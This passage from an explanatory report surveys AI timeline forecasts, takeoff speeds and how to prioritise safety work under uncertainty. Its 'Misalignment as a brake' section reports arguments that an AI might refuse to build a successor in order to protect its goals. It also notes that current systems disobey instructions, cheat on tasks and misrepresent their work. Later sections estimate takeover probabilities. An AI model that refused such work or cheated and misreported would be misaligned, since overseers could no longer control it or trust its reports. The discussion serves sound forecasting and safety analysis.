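Patel replied that general improvements show up on many measures at once. Google researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, but it also worked for generating text and images. Developers first refined reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, then found them useful elsewhere. These examples show that a narrow test can lead to a broadly useful method. However, people chose the tests and noticed what else the methods could do, and a fully automated company would need AI to do both.

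A hard-to-check task slows the loop only as much as research depends on it. If AI did everything else, people could spend all their time choosing what to measure and judging results, and progress might be several times faster than today. But their speed would eventually limit the loop, because a company cannot copy its experienced researchers as it can a model.

### Misalignment as a brake

The research might also slow down because AI systems cannot trust their successors. *Alignment might be hard for us and easy for them* (frmsaul, 2026) describes this argument before disputing it. If people find it hard to give an AI the goals they intend, an AI may find it equally hard to pass its own goals on to the next model. An AI that understood this might hold back capabilities research until it had made progress on alignment, or refuse to build a successor.

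frmsaul replies that alignment may be easier for machines. Human values may be narrow, as the range of temperatures that people find comfortable is narrow. Most people would reject a future that had almost everything they care about but lacked, say, conscious experience. An AI with broader tastes might accept a successor whose goals were only roughly like its own.

Both sides of this argument are speculative because they depend on the goals of systems that do not exist. A refusal would also have to survive the company's efforts to train it away and competition from companies whose AI did not refuse. Even then, a refusal would offer little reassurance if the AI were only protecting goals that people did not share.

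Misalignment can also slow research by making the work unreliable. Chan and colleagues note that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done, so people have to step in. As long as that continues, a company gains less from automation than its output of code suggests. The company has a strong commercial reason to fix the faults it can see, so the slowdown is temporary unless the faults become harder to detect.

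### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue against expecting a fast takeoff in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its effects on the economy and society will take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean minor.

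They distinguish AI methods from applications and adoption. A new method, such as the large language model, gives AI new abilities, but somebody then has to build products around it, and people and firms have to decide to use them and reorganise their work. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* give an AI code editor as an example of a product and individuals making simple apps with it as an example of early adoption. Each stage has its own speed limits, so faster invention alone need not bring the later stages forward by much.

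For example, AI might design a better production process for a factory in an afternoon, but the owner still has to buy machines, retrain staff and satisfy a safety inspector. If invention takes one year and putting the invention to use takes 19, making invention ten times as fast shortens the total from 20 years to about 19.

This argument is strongest for the spread of AI through the economy. It bears less on a software intelligence explosion, where an AI company invents the method, builds the tool and adopts it itself. Narayanan comes close to conceding this in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote. He defends the framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement, which is what people with 2027 timelines predict.

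Narayanan does not expect AI self-improvement to change everything, even if it happens. In a September note on Anthropic's automation figures, he argued that automating tasks differs from automating a whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. He thinks AI can take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, but that people will still do the essential work between tasks that is hard to formalise. Even successful self-improvement would, in his view, meet bottlenecks outside the company.

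### What 2026 has tested

Software engineering is the best test so far, because AI is further ahead there than in most professions. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide the work into deciding what to build, building it and delivering it. AI has compressed the building, but they expect that better models alone will not take over the other two parts from people. They think the evidence is strong enough to reject the idea that AI causes mass layoffs once it reaches a certain level of ability.

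By September, according to Narayanan, AI was writing nearly all the code at many companies. These companies shipped software moderately faster but still needed engineers, and it was unclear whether users were better off. This supports the premise that AI can take over a large share of a job's tasks without taking over the job. It cannot show what would happen if AI also became good at deciding and delivering.

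The expectation of slow adoption has been less accurate for software. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call the adoption of AI there exceptionally rapid. They point out that software has very few regulatory barriers, so hospitals and courts may well adopt AI more slowly. But AI research also has few such barriers, and is probably closer to software than to medicine.

METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled is also some evidence against a speed limit on invention. Narayanan would answer that researchers can become more productive while their field does not. AI may make this worse by leading everyone to similar ideas, and real progress often becomes clear only in hindsight. This worry is reasonable for fields where results are hard to judge, but it does not apply well to mathematics, where AI has solved famous problems and others can check the proofs.

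Nobody has yet tested the premise that matters most for 2027, that people will remain a bottleneck in AI research. Anthropic's highest level of automation was still at 0% in the figures Narayanan discussed, so people were still a bottleneck, as he would predict. But forecasters who expect a Superhuman AI Researcher would also have predicted this for September 2026.

### Takeoff in the physical world

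People who agree that AI will automate research by 2028 can still expect very different lives in 2030. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) argued in February that differing expectations about how fast AI will then change the world explain much of the remaining disagreement about AI risk. Many people who worry little about extinction now expect AGI soon, but think it will take a long time to transform the world.

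Cotra proposes measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. If, in 2028, AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in these fields, the measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, the fields then make in each calendar year.

On a fast-takeoff view, a software loop produces vastly superhuman AI within months, while physical technology barely changes. That AI then takes months, weeks or even days to develop inventions that would have taken people centuries. On a slow-takeoff view, the loop needs robots and automated factories as well as better algorithms, so physical progress speeds up earlier and more gradually, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect no takeoff at all, and think AI will only make research modestly faster or keep it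 from slowing down.

These views differ on how much a short lead or a pause would matter. If technology advances 1.2 years in each calendar year, a six-month lead in AI gives a country about seven months of technological progress. If it advances 100 years in each, the same lead amounts to 50 years of progress, which could be enough to overpower every rival. Similarly, a pause of a year or two would accomplish little at the slower rate but might be invaluable at the faster one.

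Some of this disagreement looks larger than it is because people define AGI differently. Cotra notes that people who expect AGI within a year or two often mean a fairly mild version of it, so they expect a longer gap between AGI and superintelligence.

Physical technology can help show afterward whether a takeoff happened, but it gives little early warning. On both the fast-takeoff and no-takeoff views, factories and laboratories should look much as they do now until the software loop has nearly finished. So an ordinary-looking economy in 2027 would be some evidence against a slow takeoff already under way, but almost none against a fast one.

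## How far forecasters disagree and how past forecasts scored

Several well-known forecasters gave new dates in November 2026, after METR published its report on Anthropic. Their figures are hard to compare because they cover different milestones and periods, and many are conditional on nobody slowing development.

### Current forecasts

Some of the most widely discussed numerical forecasts come from two Dwarkesh Patel interviews, one with Paul Christiano and the other with Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. Christiano formerly led AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Patel gave his own forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

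The latest AGI forecasts from a broad panel date from April and May. They come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and are covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has a long-running AGI question that requires robotic skills as well as expert knowledge, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the October *State of AI Report* with the prediction "AGI 2027", but Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that he did not define AGI.

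| Forecaster | When given | Milestone | Forecast | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, to Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence that could overthrow a government | About one in three within a year | Development does not slow |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
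| Kokotajlo, to Patel | November 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 | None stated |
| Kokotajlo, to Patel | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | None stated |
| Erdil, to Patel | November 2026 | The same intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 | None stated |
| Erdil, to Patel | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | None stated |
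| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat below 50% in 2027 | A pause or pacing would delay it |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 | None stated |
| Tadepalli | November 2026 | TED-AI | Unlikely in 2027; no number | None stated |
| Benaich, quoted by Lee | October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 | None stated |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | April 2025 | AI transforms the economy and society | Over decades; no single date | No discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement |
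| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, by the panel's definition | Median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, by the panel's definition | Median 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Metaculus community | Before November 2026 | AGI, including robotics | August 2032 | None stated |

### What remains once the milestones match

Forecasters who rely on METR's evidence disagree fairly little about when AI research will be automated. Kokotajlo gives slightly better than even odds that it will be fully automated in 2027, and Mowshowitz gives somewhat less than even odds of a superhuman AI researcher that year. Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody slowed development and nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028.

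Christiano's and the AI Futures Project's forecasts are also closer than they look. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of AI much better than humans at almost everything, which is more demanding than TED-AI, and his one-year window closes several weeks before the end of 2027. His forecast is therefore compatible with the AI Futures Project's 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028.

Patel describes Erdil's and Kokotajlo's probabilities as referring to the same event, so the two do disagree. Erdil's 20% equals odds of one to four, and he would reach even odds after seeing evidence four times as likely if the explosion is coming as if it is not. That is substantial evidence, but a single striking result could provide it. Patel writes that both thought the difference was not huge and that either number called for a serious plan.

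Erdil's median of 2040 is consistent with a 20% chance before 2029, although it sounds much more sceptical. If both figures refer to roughly the same level of AI, the chance of arrival is about 10% a year until the end of 2028 and then about 4% a year until 2040. The chance may be higher in the early years because a software explosion could happen soon, while progress without one will have to wait for more chips and real-world data. "Full automation" may also include physical work, which would push the median later.

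Erdil differs more from the LEAP panel than from Kokotajlo. The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, a 25% chance that it would come by 2039. Multiplying these gives a 20% chance by 2039, which is only a rough estimate because the two medians may belong to different people. Erdil, the sceptic in Patel's interview, gives about the same probability to a more demanding event ten years earlier. For the panel, the same calculation gives a 40% chance of AGI by the headline date of 2050, so the unconditional median is later than 2050.

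The panel's definition does not easily explain such late dates. It requires a system that is commercially available, costs no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The price limit and the need to cover every occupation make the definition harder to meet, but it requires less skill than TED-AI, which must beat the top experts.

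How the question resolves may matter more. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when more than half the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, which could be well after it does. According to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had also revised its first LEAP report because of an error in how it had framed a question about panelists' future opinions.

The panel also answered before METR's report and most of the year's mathematical results. But its answers about METR's time horizon suggest that many experts did not expect the existing trend to last. When the survey opened, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling every seven months, but did not expect eight hours until 2030. That is little more than one further doubling in at least three years. Either experts thought progress would slow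 abruptly after 2026, or they didn't check one answer against the other. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

Early LEAP results also showed that experts disagreed widely about how fast AI will progress, according to a summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. A single median doesn't show this spread, which can include people whose views are close to Kokotajlo's and others who expect AGI late in the century, if at all.

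The Metaculus date is even harder to compare with the others because the AI must withstand expert questioning designed to expose it as a machine and have robotic skills such as assembling a car from instructions. Someone could expect TED-AI in 2028 and still consider August 2032 reasonable for meeting all these requirements. The forecast has also been unstable. In 2023 it stood at October 2031, after moving about 25 years closer in a single year.

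### Probabilities of takeover and catastrophe

Christiano told Patel that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. This differs from the one-in-three chance of superintelligence, since people could build superintelligence and keep control of it. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Mowshowitz summarises Christiano as giving a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. That figure is consistent with the 10% because it has no one-year limit.

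Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that in mid-2026, LEAP experts gave a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. It contrasts these forecasts with a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades, which it attributes to Dario Amodei. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that the panel's question defined a catastrophe as one directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population.

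The two questions differ because a takeover need not kill anyone. But this difference can explain the gap only if very few takeovers would kill a tenth of humanity. If the chance of a takeover within a year is 10%, and more than about 3% of takeovers would kill that many people, then the panel's 0.3% is too low even for the first year.

In an earlier project, 22 people who disagreed about AI risk estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the concerned group's estimate as 20% and the sceptics' as 0.12%, which differ by a factor of more than 160. The concerned participants were all domain experts, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters.

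### Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who had argued the previous year that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, published *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which informally compares various groups' forecasts with about 18 months of benchmark scores, company revenue and other measures. Todd noted which groups had predicted faster or slower progress than occurred, and whether the results for five of Todd's own formal forecasts were consistent with the ranges given at the time.

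| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
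| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Of Todd's own five forecasts, three were within range and the other two, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, predicted much slower progress than occurred. Todd had also given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of the last kind by December 2027.

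Company leaders were the main group that had been too optimistic. Todd found that what they predicted for six months ahead usually took six to 18 months. In AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), only one of the five bold predictions settled by September came true. The failures included Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code and one by Sam Altman about agents joining the workforce in 2025. This seems to contradict Todd's findings, but a pass-or-fail grade treats a prediction that comes true a few months late the same as one that never does. The site also collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are probably less accurate than most.

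Survey respondents' forecasts for 2025 were more accurate than Todd's review would suggest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, against a result of 40.7%, and the forecast for RE-Bench was also about right. Respondents expected 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and the best model reached 72.6%. Their one large error was on the cybersecurity test Cybench, where their forecast was 20 points too low. They were forecasting no more than about a year ahead, while many of the worst errors in Todd's review concerned later dates.

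Todd attributes the slow forecasts partly to uncertainty in early 2025, when nobody knew whether the faster AI progress of 2024 would last. Many of Todd's figures were about halfway between the old trend and the new one, and progress then stayed on the new one. Todd had also misread benchmark scores. When scores grow by a constant percentage, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so low scores can rise much faster than their early gains suggest.

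These errors are also not independent, because anyone who expected the faster trend to fade would have underestimated progress in mathematics, coding and time horizons all at once. Forecasters were right on the important question of whether AI would have a large effect on GDP or employment by now, predicting that it would not. An earlier Open Philanthropy analysis of a Metaculus tournament similarly found that benchmark performance improved faster than predicted, while some other indicators, such as computing power, grew more slowly.

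A good general forecasting record is not enough to decide whose AI forecasts to believe. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with domain experts on 38 questions from 2022 and found them about equally accurate overall. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. The platforms' forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Advanced AI might be another such area.

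### Bias among forecasters

Company leaders have an interest in making their products sound powerful, and Todd's finding that they were somewhat too fast is consistent with that bias. But forecasters' interests don't all bias them in the same direction. Erdil works at Google DeepMind, which might lose a great deal from a slowdown. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano wants developers to stop improving their algorithms for now, even though he sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee. Christiano was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people share this view. The AI Futures Project has a reputational stake in 2027 because it made the year famous.

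The November forecasts are also much less independent than the length of the table suggests. METR's report was the largest influence on the AI Futures Project, and Christiano cited it too. Patel used it in an essay he researched partly with Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, and then interviewed Christiano and Kokotajlo. Häggström (2026) wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that Patel's interview with Christiano had added to his reasons for shortening his own timeline. If METR overestimated the acceleration, all of their forecasts are probably too early, and Anthropic's redactions make METR's estimate hard for outsiders to check.

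Tadepalli calls people's reactions to the report "suspiciously asymmetric", and probability theory gives this suspicion some support. Forecasters who expect new evidence to raise their estimate on average should raise it already. Someone at 20% who expects an 80% chance of evidence that would raise this to 24% must therefore also expect a 20% chance of evidence that would cut it to 4%. Since small rises can be much more likely than large falls, a run of upward revisions doesn't prove bias, but it is suspicious if the same people would have ignored a disappointing result.

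The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later during 2025 and has since moved them earlier. LEAP panelists have barely changed their forecasts. Among those who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, experts' average expectation of AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity.

Mowshowitz explains the sudden revisions in the opposite way, arguing that people who changed their minds in November should have done so earlier. Todd's review supports this for benchmarks and revenue. The review is a good reason to expect the LEAP panel's dates to be too late, but it doesn't show by how many years, because none of the forecasts Todd scored was about AI doing research without people. An expert could have badly underestimated AI's progress on FrontierMath and still be right that research needs judgment that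 AI will lack for a long time.

Some predictions for 2027 will be easier to score than others. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Patel says Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Lee points out that "AGI 2027" will be much harder to grade without a definition. Benaich has graded strictly before, though, counting two of the previous year's ten predictions as correct, five as partly right and three as failed.

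## From arrival dates to priorities

Erdil and Kokotajlo gave very different odds of an intelligence explosion before 2029, yet both thought their own odds called for a serious plan. What belongs in such a plan depends on how likely each arrival date is and on how much each project would achieve by then. Expected value combines the two:

value of a project = sum over all years *t* of (probability that AI arrives in year *t*) × (risk the project removes if AI arrives in year *t*)

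Risk here means the probability of a catastrophe, in percentage points. In the simplest version of the rule, a project that is not ready when AI arrives removes no risk.

### How a small disagreement can reverse a ranking

In an example with invented numbers, a funder can pay for one of two projects. The quick one lowers the risk by 1 point no matter when AI arrives. The slow one takes five years and lowers the risk by 3 points, but only if AI arrives later than that.

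| Chance that AI takes more than five years | Value of the quick project | Value of the slow project |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 40% | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 70% | 1.0 | 2.1 |

The ranking flips when the chance is one third, because 3 × 1/3 = 1. Two people who put the chance at 30% and 40% would therefore fund different projects, even though they hardly disagree about AI. But choosing the wrong project matters little near the threshold. Choosing the slow project at 30% loses only 0.1 points, while choosing the quick one at 70% loses 1.1.

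A slow project is the better choice if its chance of being ready in time is greater than the quick project's benefit divided by its own, so a slow project with ten times the benefit needs only a 10% chance. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, used this reasoning in his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*. A book takes about five years to have much effect, including planning, writing and publishing. Ord gave a one-in-five chance that transformative AI would come sooner, so a new book kept 80% of its value. He guessed that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI, because it is often several times better than the second best.

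Someone who puts the chance of arrival within five years at 60% should instead cut the book's value to 40% of the original. That is a much larger loss, but the book would still be a better choice than any quick alternative worth less than 40% of the book's original value.

"Arrival" in this rule has to mean the event after which the project can no longer help. In the slower takeoffs that Cotra describes, that event could come years after AGI. A three-year project that starts now would finish after a Superhuman AI Researcher that arrived in 2027, but still in time to help if the point of no return comes in 2030.

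Treating arrival as a deadline may also be too crude. *Timelines to what?* suggests weighting each period by how many of the important decisions about AI will fall in it, since some come before the main milestones and others after. Its example is a person choosing between a master's degree and starting work at once. With a probability distribution in place of a single median date, the degree is only slightly better. Its advantage is clearer with weights that Ryan Greenblatt endorsed, which put 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. If importance is spread evenly within each period, about two-thirds of it falls after the end of 2031, when a five-year project started now would finish.

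Unfinished work may be worth something too. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* points out that people could hand an incomplete line of research to AI systems doing research, which would then not have to rely only on their own judgment. If the slow project in the example removed half a point when AI arrived early, it would become the better choice once the chance of late arrival passed 20%, instead of 33%. This helps only if the AI does the work faithfully and someone still has time to use the results. The argument also applies much better to research than to something like a half-finished training course.

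### Whether effort achieves more if AI comes early

The example assumes that the quick project helps equally whenever AI arrives. If it removed 3 points when AI arrives early and 1 point when AI arrives late, the slow project would need a 60% chance of late arrival to match it. How much a project achieves in a given scenario is often called its leverage, and it can matter as much as the scenario's probability.

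One reason to expect high leverage is neglect. If AI comes soon, few people will have had time to work on making it safe, so each of them may matter more. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this into a formula. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total work on it might add about the same chance of solving it. An extra year of one researcher's time then adds ten times as much in a field that will receive 1,000 researcher-years as in one that will receive 10,000. The value of work aimed at early arrival, relative to work aimed at late arrival, is

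(*p*ₑ / *p*ₗ) × (*n*ₑ / *n*ₗ) × (*R*ₗ / *R*ₑ)

where *e* stands for early and *l* for late. The *p* terms are the probabilities of the two scenarios, and the *R* terms are the total work each problem will receive before someone needs the solution. The *n* terms measure how relevant today's work will turn out to be, which is usually greater for problems close at hand.

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate three ratios. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these medians, work aimed at early arrival was about three times as valuable as work aimed at later arrival, even though early arrival seemed far less likely. But individual answers for the last ratio alone ranged from 1.4 to 30, and using one person's estimates instead of another's could reverse the result.

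That calculation assumes a fixed amount of future work. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes the opposite extreme, in which today's work attracts more people, so adding 1% to the work done so far makes the total 1% higher at every later date. The value of extra work then depends on how much work each problem has already received. With the median estimates, work aimed at late arrival is about one and a half times as valuable as work aimed at early arrival. The truth probably lies between the two models, which is why Cotton-Barratt concluded only weakly that early scenarios deserved more attention.

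These figures do not apply today, because "soon" meant within 20 years of 2015, which covers most of the dates now in dispute. The formula is still useful. Suppose early arrival has a 30% chance and late arrival 70%, and that today's work is equally relevant to both. Work aimed at early arrival is then better if the late scenario will receive more than 2.3 times as much work in total. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) reports that effective altruism, a movement whose members have funded much AI safety work, has grown by 10–25% a year. If safety work grows at those rates, the total in 2035 will be between 2.1 and 6 times the total in 2027. That range includes 2.3, so work aimed at either scenario could be better.

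Forethought also adds the value of a future without an AI takeover to the simple rule. Preventing a takeover is worth more if that future would be good, and how good it would be also depends on the date. Two Forethought researchers made rough estimates for full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Both rated the future after avoiding takeover highest for 2035, about 30–50% above 2027. An early, fast takeoff makes it easier for a few people to seize power, while a late one gives authoritarian governments more influence. If the dates were equally likely, then by these estimates someone who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario should concentrate on 2027 only if they could cut it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points there.

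Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet that condition. Funders may not, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend effectively until new organisations exist and new staff have training. Forethought tentatively favours the 2045 scenario for work on what happens after people avoid a takeover, such as preventing a coup. The two researchers admitted they might have ranked the dates differently on another day, so the distinctions between kinds of work and between kinds of resources are more useful than the percentages.

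### Spending now or saving for later

Money and skill can grow if people wait to use them. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) separates the reasons to act early from the reasons to wait. The main reason to wait is nearsightedness, meaning that a researcher working on a distant danger may choose the wrong danger or the wrong approach, or do something others would have done anyway. Ord thought specialised research could easily be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later.

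Other work gains from an early start. Correcting a movement's course helps more the sooner it happens, and people have longer to use skills they acquire early. An hour spent recruiting could plausibly produce a hundred hours of work later. In some research, each step depends on the last, so adding people at the end cannot make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this last point because he did not know how many years the steps would take.

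In 2014 the median AI expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and Ord suggested spending the following decade mostly on direction, training and growth, and leaving specialised research for later. Someone who now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 can accept Ord's reasoning and reach the opposite conclusion, because the danger is close enough to see and new recruits would have little time to contribute.

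A fund that earns 8.5% a year, roughly the historical return on American shares, grows by half in five years. If money is useless after AI arrives, and a dollar otherwise does as much good later as now, saving for five years does more good than spending now only if the chance of AI arriving in that time is below one third. At 20% annual growth, that threshold rises to 60%.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a fuller model. A single funder divides money each year between safety research, influence over AI developers and savings. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so extra money does little when preparation is hopelessly inadequate or already ample, and most in between. The funder chooses a schedule to maximise

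∫ *p*(*t*) × *Q*(*t*) × e^(−*dt*) d*t*

where *p*(*t*) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time *t*, *Q*(*t*) is the chance that it then goes well, and *d* discounts later success for other catastrophes that might happen first. This is the rule from the start of the section in continuous form. The table gives the best average yearly spending up to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital. Some entries are ranges because Cook and Corlouer's text gives slightly different figures in different places.

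| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Funders concerned with AI risk were then spending at most 3% a year, less than in any cell. A hard problem calls for faster spending with a 2030 median but slower spending with a 2040 or 2050 median, because the funder can then save until there is enough money to reach the steep part of the curve.

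The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook spent as little as five minutes on some of them. It also assumes that spending cannot delay AGI, although delay is one of the things a funder might most want to buy. Cook and Corlouer thought its biggest weakness was how poorly it modeled other people's research, especially for long timelines. The model's conclusion that funders should spend faster if they expect AGI sooner is more believable than its percentages.

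Savings can also lose their value before they are spent. More than half of the $32 billion that Cook and Corlouer counted as effective altruist wealth in October 2022 belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the next month. Much of the movement's present wealth comes from stakes in AI companies, which should be worth most if AI advances quickly, when there is least time to spend the proceeds. Forethought expects that if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, safety funders will be rich but unable to use most of their money effectively before then.

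Money spent late is more useful if people get a clear warning. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a "fire alarm" that reveals the exact arrival date six months ahead raises the expected chance of success by 36%, even if the funder can spend only 10% of the remaining money in that time. METR's November report was a much less clear warning, since forecasters who read it still disagree by years about the arrival date.

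### The case for acting as if timelines are short

Some people conclude that they should plan for early arrival even if they think it less likely than not. Greenblatt took this view in a comment on Ord's *Broad Timelines*. He gave a 25% chance of full automation of AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five, and thought most people should focus on short timelines. He argued that scenarios in which AI arrives early are more neglected and more dangerous, and that they are easier to plan for because the world would still look like the present. He also expected work designed for early arrival to remain fairly useful if AI came later, more so than work designed for late arrival would be if AI came early.

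The invented example shows how much this case depends on leverage. At Greenblatt's 50%, the slow project is worth 1.5 points. If the quick project removes 1 point whenever AI arrives, it is worth less than the slow one. If it removes 3 points when AI arrives early and 1 when it arrives late, it is worth 2 points, which is more. His probabilities alone do not support his advice, so anyone who follows it should be fairly confident that effort achieves more when time is short.

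Greater danger is only partial evidence of this. Delaney suggests in *What timelines to act on* that half of the catastrophes might fall in the earliest 20% of arrival dates, which would require AI to be four times as dangerous on those dates as on the rest. A very dangerous world offers more risk to remove, but a small project may change nothing there, as with funding on the flat lower part of Cook and Corlouer's curve. Mowshowitz had not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027. If no such plan exists, most of the leverage in 2027 may come from gaining time.

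Delaney also argues that someone who prepares for early arrival and turns out to be wrong still has time to change plans, while someone who wrongly prepares for late arrival does not. Suppose a person spends a year on the quick project and then starts the slow one. The delay matters only if AI arrives in the sixth year. If that has a 5% chance, the expected loss is 0.15 points, far less than the full point gained from the quick project. But the calculation fails if the slow project cannot wait, for instance because a university place or political opening would be gone by then. Delaney adds that many people in AI safety are early in their careers and would have more influence if AI came later.

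### What a missed date costs

Acting on an early date can use up resources that people would need later. A funder who spends 35% of the remaining capital each year has 27% left after three years, before investment returns, while one who spends 10% a year has 73% left. If AI then takes another decade to arrive, the first funder will have much less to offer when new organisations are ready to use the money.

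Credibility may be harder to rebuild than savings. Ord warns in *Broad Timelines* that forecasters who name a year may mean it as a median, but most people hear it as the date when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He expected some of this in 2027 because so many people had heard of the AI 2027 scenario. Cotton-Barratt noticed a similar problem in 2015. A 1% risk can be well worth preparing for, but in most of the 99% of cases where nothing happens, the risk will look in hindsight as if it never existed. Large efforts that convey confidence in an early date could then make it harder to get people to pay attention to a later arrival, which is more likely.

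The expected-value rule can account for such damage if it lets a project have a negative effect. Suppose a public campaign built around 2027 removes 1 point of risk if AI arrives early but adds half a point if it arrives late, because politicians stop listening. With a 70% chance of late arrival, the campaign's expected value is 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.05 points. The campaign could avoid much of that damage by giving a probability instead of a year.

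A reader of *Broad Timelines* doubted that a focus on early arrival does so little harm, and gave a more troubling example. The reader wrote that AI companies use the possibility that AI is coming soon to justify building frontier models themselves, which brings it closer. Ord has a related worry about people who abandon their principles to please the companies or politicians now in charge. If AI comes in 2035, quite different people may be in charge, and the compromise will have achieved nothing.

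Individuals bear the loss when they abandon their training. Another reader observed that a college student could throw away a career to try to stop superintelligence, but could do it only once. In Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord discussed the opposite fear, of spending years on a project that AI suddenly makes pointless. He thinks people give this fear too much weight, because feeling like a "chump" afterwards does not show that the decision was wrong when they made it. The same applies to a student who left university expecting superintelligence in 2027, if it did not arrive. Both should judge their choice by what they could have known at the time, including how hard it would be to reverse.

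### Planning for both cases

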